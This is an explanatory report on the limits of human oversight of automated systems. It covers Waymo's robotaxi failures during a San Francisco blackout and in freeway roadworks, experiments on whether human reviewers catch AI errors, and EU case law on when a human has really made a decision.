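According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymos directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

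Some of the cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff might have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. This is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of traffic lights that were out. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. But the wider congestion does not excuse Waymo for the cars that blocked the ambulance and fire crews.

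Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The first complaint about a stalled Waymo had reached the city's 311 information line more than three hours earlier, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. Few people who want an operator to stop its system can phone its chief executive, but San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had done so. He said he asked for the cars to leave the road "immediately" and that the company complied (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

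Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. A fleet of cars takes longer to shut down than a chatbot because every car on the road needs somewhere to park. Waymo had its cars pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves. Tow truck operators told Axios that they had been moving Waymos for hours before service resumed on Sunday.

### Why staffing for an average day fails

Remote staff can quickly fall behind when requests surge. Suppose a hypothetical fleet sends 300 requests an hour, and each takes an agent two minutes. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 10 people busy. If the cars send 6,000 requests an hour during a power cut, the work rises to 12,000 minutes and needs 200 people.

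With 70 people on duty, the operator can answer only 2,100 requests an hour. After 20 minutes, 2,000 requests have arrived and agents have answered 700, leaving 1,300 in the queue. The next car to send a request will wait about 37 minutes. The queue then grows more slowly because the cars stopped in the road waiting for an answer send no new requests.

On an ordinary day, a dozen agents would be enough for this fleet. The cars meet unrelated problems, such as a badly parked lorry or a burst water main, so one request doesn't make another more likely. If requests arrive independently at an average of 300 an hour, the standard deviation is √300, or about 17. An hour with more than 350 requests would be very rare, and 12 agents could answer 350. A manager with months of such records would see no reason to employ 200 agents.

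A power cut breaks the assumption that cars will need help independently of one another. The cars run the same software and face the same dark signals, so they all need help at once. Stalled cars also lead to more calls from firefighters and more work for tow trucks, which then have to get through the traffic. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline.

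Hiring 200 agents would be expensive, because 190 of them would usually have nothing to do. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars in the example could cross 19 out of 20 dark signals without an agent's confirmation, the 6,000 requests would fall to 300.

Waymo has mainly taken this approach. It updated its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The drawback is that fewer crossings get a human check, so the company has to be confident that the check was rarely needed. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings took place without incident, which offers some support for this, although agents had confirmed some of them.

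The company also says it has given its hotline staff more training, introduced a way to put urgent problems first and improved staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March 2026, its product manager Chinmay Jain said it could add remote staff to match demand. But another manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many people it had added for surges and would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to the cars' software. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, afterwards called Waymo's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

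Some of the city's supervisors also objected to relying on agents in the Philippines. Jain said the agents' location had made no difference, and the figures support him. The median one-way delay for a message between a car and an agent is 250 milliseconds for agents overseas and 150 milliseconds for those in the US, and neither delay matters much when a car has been stationary for several minutes.

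After the power cut, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut, and it might also damage the mobile network. Cars could not then reach remote agents, however many were on duty. Each car therefore needs a safe way to act when nobody answers.

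Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that it already has such a requirement. If no remote specialist responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). City streets offer fewer places to pull over, and a stop that is safe for the people in the car can endanger someone waiting for an ambulance. A useful rule for a driverless taxi would be to clear the junction before waiting for remote staff to answer.

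Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators of autonomous vehicles to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This would have spared the dispatcher 53 minutes on hold, but it might not have helped to get a car moved. The fire department says that Waymo's remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even after someone reaches them.

### Closed freeway lanes

During the power cut, the cars sent remote staff too many requests. In 2026, some drove into freeway roadworks because the software did not recognise the closure or prioritised avoiding something else. A system in which remote staff wait for requests offers little protection against such mistakes.

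Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

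In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because it owns them all, it could send them new software instead of taking them to a garage. The update improved their recognition of roadworks and made them slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance when a car enters one, which partly addresses the problem of cars driving into closures without requesting help. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

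The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

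California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The bar remains until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused all its US freeway operations, which affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as its two Californian freeway markets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

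Both the DMV and Waymo can be right. Even if each entry into a closed lane carried a 20 per cent chance of a collision, there would be about a 9 per cent chance (0.8¹¹) of eleven entries without one. A short run without collisions is therefore weak evidence of how much danger people working behind the cones face.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls covering its fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a fix for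 closed lanes, and its cars remained off the freeways.

Keeping cars off freeways is a crude but dependable limit. It doesn't require the software to recognise roadworks, and the cars can still carry passengers on city streets. The June recall shows that Waymo can also make a change across its whole fleet within two weeks. Knowing whether a change has worked is harder. The cars entered closed lanes again about three months after freeway service resumed, and federal investigators are now examining whether Waymo's remedy for illegally passing stopped school buses worked. Most of the school bus incidents happened after the company said it had deployed that remedy.

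### The crash record

Waymo's best defence is its overall safety record. Rivers reports that, by the company's count, its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo told the March hearing that in San Francisco its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

Waymo divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas, based largely on police records. The comparison has some weaknesses. People do not report every crash, so the human rate has to be adjusted. Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different roads or drive at different times. Waymo also carries out the analysis itself. These weaknesses alone would struggle to explain a reduction of more than 80 per cent, but that figure is an average over all the miles the cars drive.

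Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles in all conditions. A driverless car has 1 per million miles in ordinary conditions but 100 in unusual ones, ten times the human rate. If one mile in 1,000 is unusual, its overall rate is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1 crashes per million miles,

or 89 per cent fewer than human drivers. The average would look excellent even though the car was far more dangerous than a person in the conditions where control matters most.

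There is no sign that Waymo's cars are that dangerous in unusual conditions. Their main failure in the power cut was of a kind that crash statistics leave out. Blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes does not count as a crash, and neither does driving through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Caution can improve the crash rate while making things worse for other people, because a car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will hit fewer things but block more traffic.

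A city could therefore reasonably welcome Waymo for its crash record and still insist on better control in emergencies. Fewer crashes may well save more people over a year than blocked roads harm, but this doesn't justify the blocked roads, because Waymo can reduce them without putting human drivers back in the cars.

### People outside the car

A passenger who is unhappy with Waymo can complain through its app and take another taxi next time, but a driver stuck behind a stopped Waymo has no account or contract with the company and can't opt out of sharing the road with its cars.

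On the evening of the power cut, people complained to the city instead. Its 311 line received 20 reports of Waymos obstructing traffic between 4:30 pm and just after 10 pm. The city could move the cars only by using its emergency crews, and its dispatchers had trouble reaching the company too. First responders moved at least two cars by hand. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, objected to her colleagues becoming "default roadside assistance".

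The usual idea of contestability does not fit these cases well. The plasterer could at least point to a decision about his account. A Waymo that stops at a dark signal has made no decision about the patient waiting for the ambulance behind it, and that patient may never learn why the ambulance was late. Someone with an injury or a damaged car can claim compensation, but few people would sue over a 15-minute delay at a junction, even if it also held up hundreds of others.

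Kayla Craig's dog, Leo, had to be put down after a Waymo hit him in San Francisco. Her mother, a regional union official, read Craig's statement at the March hearing, which the city had called to discuss the power cut. The city's supervisors could question Waymo, but the state has most of the authority to regulate its cars.

Bystanders therefore depend heavily on state regulators. The DMV's freeway ban protected construction workers who had no contract with Waymo, and none of them had to prove an injury first. But regulators respond most readily to visible incidents, such as the car's attempt to pass the highway patrol, which was captured in a widely shared video. They are less likely to notice many short delays spread across a city.

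Operators could report how long their cars block traffic, as well as how many stop. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the power cut. Operators could also display a phone number and a vehicle number on each car, so that a bystander could report a problem to someone able to move the car.

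## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes

Waymo responded to the power cut by having remote staff check fewer of its cars' decisions. Many lawmakers and other operators count on human checks to catch mistakes, and expect better final decisions when a person has the power to override the system.

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes by having people decide the same cases with and without its advice. The better studies also score the AI on its own. A bank deciding whether to buy a fraud system compares analysts who have it with analysts who don't, to see if it helps them. To learn whether an analyst's review helps customers with frozen accounts, researchers need to compare the system's decisions with and without that review.

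### Green's critique of oversight policies

Much of the current argument goes back to Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, some required a person to have discretion over the decision, and some required "meaningful" oversight.

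Green argued that none of these policies works reliably. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion does little good if people use it badly, and Green cited evidence that they do. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Policies that require meaningful oversight usually expect the reviewer to understand the system, but studies had found that explanations could increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. As a counterexample, Green mentioned that staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County overrode many of its errors.

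His second objection was that promising human oversight makes officials feel safer adopting a faulty algorithm, and that when the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on frontline staff who had little control over it. Green wanted agencies to publish evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

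A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied the kind of people who would do the reviewing. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how productive and trustworthy every applicant had been.

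They used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

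The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which discriminated. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias. But the AI's advice still shifted choices slightly in a consistent direction, and across thousands of choices this was enough to reverse the group's preference between men and women.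 Participants often overrode the AI, but not in order to correct its bias, so their overrides did not cancel out the effect.

They also had little reason to prevent discrimination. Nobody asked them to, and their pay rewarded only performance, which the generic AI predicted more accurately. The experiment shows what professionals do about a biased system when fairness is left to their own initiative, as it may be in practice. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines.

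The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving reviewers guidelines on when to override the AI, a way to justify their overrides, and data on their own performance and biases. It also recommends that operators monitor the final decisions for bias, since testing the AI alone would miss any bias the reviewers add. These proposals draw on the interviews and on workshops with experts and policymakers, but the experiment did not test them.

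### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers check all 1,000 and correct 60 per cent of the errors, or 30 decisions. They also wrongly override 10 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 95 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 115.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override. For yes-or-no decisions, the error rate after review is

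*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With an error rate of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 19. Reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one, but in the example they are only six times as likely. If they still caught 60 per cent of the errors, they would have to override less than 3.2 per cent of the correct decisions. This gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the ratio must exceed 99.

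Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 30 out of 125 are. An operator could check this condition without knowing the system's error rate by having a second expert investigate a random sample of overrides.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If each of the system's errors did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongful override, review would be worthwhile even in this example. A bank might reach that ratio if its system mostly errs by freezing honest customers' accounts and its reviewers mostly err by releasing small suspicious payments.

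Another remedy is to tell reviewers to override less readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a detection problem, like spotting a faint signal on a radar screen, and gives a formula for how strong the evidence of a mistake should be before a reviewer acts on it. If one counts only the costs of mistakes, the evidence should be at least

(1 − *e*)/*e* × (cost of a wrongful override)/(cost of a missed error)

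times as likely to appear when the decision is wrong as when it is right. With a 5 per cent error rate and equal costs, that is 19 times. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the reviewers in the example, if they applied this standard with the same ability to tell right from wrong, would catch about 6 of the 50 errors and wrongly override about 3 correct decisions. That leaves 47 errors. Caution stops the reviewers from doing damage, but they now contribute almost nothing.

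Human reviewers need better evidence to contribute more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A person who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would always improve on the AI. Real people tend to double-count evidence that the AI has already used, so once the AI is good enough, it does better alone. If the two have largely the same information, that point comes as soon as the AI is better than the person. An analyst therefore adds little by rereading the file that the fraud system has already scored, but can add more by asking the plasterer for his invoice, which gives them information the system did not have.

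### Doctors and programmers as reviewers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

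By that measure the AI was a great help to the physicians. But their counts also imply that the AI alone would have been right 87.5 per cent of the time:

| | Decisions | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer wrong | 92 | 61 |
| AI's answer right | 644 | 67 |
| **Total** | **736** | **128** |

As reviewers, the physicians avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors, or 34 per cent, and rejected about 10 per cent of its correct answers. They made 128 errors in total, but would have made only 92 by accepting every answer. They were answering exam questions and could not examine a patient, as they could in a clinic. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind current models, and a better AI would leave reviewers fewer errors to find.

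In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the AI's citations supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations for themselves, so the difference may partly reflect which questions were hard. Still, it suggests that reviewers are less likely to catch an error that comes with a plausible source, such as a denial letter that cites a real rule which doesn't apply.

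In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led them to replace a correct assessment with a wrong one. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

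Newer AI agents give reviewers a finished piece of work instead of a single answer. In an experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks. Sometimes its work was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it contained a hidden defect. Participants who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it. Operators therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unable to judge an agent's work.

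### What the combined evidence shows

The largest synthesis of this research covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 comparisons. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different tasks. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

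The second result rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results also varied widely between experiments, and many of the tasks, such as writing, do not involve checking decisions. But the same researchers had already found this pattern in 2024, in a largely separate set of studies, mostly of earlier kinds of AI.

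The 2024 results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This is to be expected, since a reviewer of a strong system has few errors to catch and many chances to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

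One exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 human experts teamed up with 16 AI agents for 24 quiz matches. The experts chose when to hand a question to an agent and when to accept its suggestion, and the teams did better than either the humans or the AI alone. The experts missed a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of opportunities and accepted a misleading one in 1.7 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways.

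Doing better than both is also a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues treat it as the hardest of three things oversight can achieve. The other two are catching a system's errors and taking over when it fails. A remote agent is still needed to take over when a self-driving car gets stuck, even if the agent never improves on the car's decisions while the car is working normally.

Since Green wrote, researchers have confirmed his central claim that people are unreliable at deciding when to override an AI system. They have also found more cases in which a person and an AI system together do well, and the results depend on the conditions more than he allowed.

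### Ways to catch more errors

**Selecting uncertain cases.** Reviewers are more useful when they mainly see cases the system is likely to get wrong. If the 100 cases the system is least certain about contain 30 of its 50 errors, the same reviewers would catch 18 of these and wrongly change 7 of the 70 correct decisions. Total errors would fall from 50 to 39, and the reviewers would do only a tenth of the work. Cases that people appeal can also contain a higher share of errors.

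The evidence for this method is promising but indirect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the most accurate policy accepted the AI's answer when it was confident and otherwise used the person's. The researchers calculated this result from answers they had already collected and did not test the policy on a new group. The policy also misses errors that the AI makes with confidence. When the human and the AI disagreed in the quiz matches, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right.

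An AI system that selects cases for review still needs good reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in US food benefits for staff to check. If staff corrected 60 per cent of the real errors flagged, instead of 80 per cent, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target by checking only the flagged cases. The number would be the same if the AI's detection rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent.

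**Planting test errors.** An operator can mix cases with known answers into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. This addresses people's well-documented tendency to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) describe students who looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the images showed one, the students missed about half of them. Taking a majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse, because a vote amplifies errors that most people make.

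In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, researchers kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20 per cent and changed only the test images. When half of the test images were cancerous, instead of 20 per cent, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Nobody in this experiment was checking an AI's output, so planting errors to help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes remains a proposal. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, reviewers made more suspicious by planted errors could easily introduce more errors than they correct. Planted cases are probably more useful for measuring how well reviewers perform, provided that the operator includes correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

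Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output should keep them from anchoring on its answer, but there is little evidence that it does. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders with clinicians. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI were not shown to do better than the AI alone. Recording reviewers' first answers also lets the operator see how often they abandon a correct decision after seeing the AI's answer.

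**Fewer cases per reviewer.** The pathology experiment supports giving reviewers fewer cases only indirectly, since it varied the time for each image rather than the length of a working day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops explored what reviewers want, such as a clear role and some insight into how the AI decides, but did not measure whether reviewers catch more errors when they have fewer cases.

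The evidence on whether explaining the AI's output helps reviewers has become more mixed since Green's article. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but this is only a correlation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions. With charts showing how ethnically biased the AI might be, participants made less biased decisions than they did alone, but the charts were only marginally better than AI advice without them. The researchers had also balanced the advice in advance, so participants had no biased AI to catch. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased advice, accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not prevent the drop (the study is also described in *AI Consilium*). *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament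 Magazine, reports another experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

A more restrictive option is to let people choose only from a short list that the system proposes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. But it would be a poor safeguard for someone like the plasterer, because the right answer may not be on the list.

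### From the laboratory to the workplace

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €4 to €6 on average for their choices and had no manager watching them. A reviewer at work may have a target, as staff at UnitedHealth allegedly did. She may have to explain each override in writing, or fear a lawsuit if she rejects the system's advice and turns out to be wrong. These pressures probably make people override less often. Reviewers would then make fewer wrongful overrides but also catch fewer errors, so accuracy could rise or fall. A reviewer who fears blame for approving a harmful decision might instead override too often.

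Errors are also usually more common in experiments than in a mature system. The dermatology AI was wrong in one decision in eight. If a reviewer is shown only one error a week, the experiments on rare targets suggest that she will miss a larger share of the errors.

Real reviewers also have some advantages over participants in experiments. Participants usually see only the information on the screen, whereas an employee can phone the customer, ask for a document or recognise a problem from last month. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of credit lending that human judgment matters most when a case is ambiguous. Experiments that use clear questions with known answers leave out most of those cases. Field studies could settle some of these questions, but they are rare. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that few studies in recruitment have compared the fairness of decisions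 by people, by AI and by the two together.

Defenders of human review also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight in the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A person who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want someone to listen to them and answer for the decision, even if a machine would have made slightly fewer mistakes.

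This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't justify every form of review. An employee who approves hundreds of decisions a morning hasn't listened to the people affected, and Green's warning about blame applies especially to her, since she is held responsible for decisions she had no time to consider. The extra 65 errors in the arithmetic example also affect people, who deserve respect too. Review on request avoids much of this conflict because the person affected gets a hearing and the reviewer gets information the system didn't have, but it doesn't help people who never ask for it.

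## European law on when a human has really decided

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given some people in the European Union a legal right to ask a person to review an automated decision. Article 22 covers only decisions in which no human played a meaningful part, so courts have had to work out how much an employee must do before a decision counts as human. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires operators of certain AI systems to have people oversee them, but those duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

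### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Art. 22 GDPR*, reproduced on GDPR.eu, protects people from decisions based only on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. Automatically refusing a loan or rejecting a job application qualifies. A chatbot's wrong answer about a fare usually doesn't qualify, because the chatbot hasn't made a decision about the customer.

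*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that Article 22 is sometimes called the "Kafka provision", and that courts and regulators rarely applied a similar rule in an earlier law. Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Many other laws also include a right to human intervention. Of the 19 policies Green found that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 let people ask for it after the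 decision.

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls compliance straightforward, giving the example of an insurer with a phone line on which a customer can ask a human to reconsider. The plasterer's experience suggests it is harder, since the first human he reached had no power to release his money. Using the right can also be slow, because the GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, or up to three months if it is complex. A bank that took eleven days, as his did, would be well within the limit, but he would still have missed his rent.

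An organisation can also avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final decision. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, tried to prevent abuse of this option with its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

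### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber's software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Two employees then reviewed each case, and both had to agree before Uber closed the account (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). Under internal protocols, they had to examine facts beyond those the software supplied. In Baum and Laux's terms, each employee was a gate. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this as enough human involvement.

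The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. In its messages, Uber gave them no details of the alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. Its privacy notice also listed closing accounts for fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

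According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court also had no examples or figures on drivers whom the review team in Kraków had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

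The fourth driver lost because Uber had explained the alleged fraud and held an interview before closing the account, and the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. That is a modest standard, because an interviewer may already have decided. Uber lost the other three cases because it could not show what its employees had done; the court did not find that they had ignored the files. A company with better records might therefore have won.

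In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each of them. In 2021 the lower court had already ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

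The appeal court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Both companies said this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court accepted that they could withhold some details, but found that refusing all information was disproportionate.

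However, it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises this because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human formally decides, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The Dutch ruling means that a company that adds real human review no longer has to explain its software under this right. The driver whom Uber interviewed also lost the claim for information.

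The other drivers had won, but in October 2023 the lower court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers. Uber had told them more about the human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part. By then it owed €584,000 in penalties, which were growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. In a newer collective action, WIE International alleges that Uber's automated pay and allocation of rides also break Article 22.

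A stricter 2024 EU directive on platform work gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt laws requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. A company that automates these decisions can therefore no longer rely on Article 22's exceptions, but a court may still have to decide whether employees like those in Kraków really made the decisions.

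### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, but lenders often buy their scores from a credit agency, which can then say that it does not make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

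On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain. After the ruling, a credit agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards that go with it, even if a loan officer at the bank makes the final decision.

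The Court did not define "draws strongly" or set a percentage. It left national courts to establish how much influence a score has in practice.

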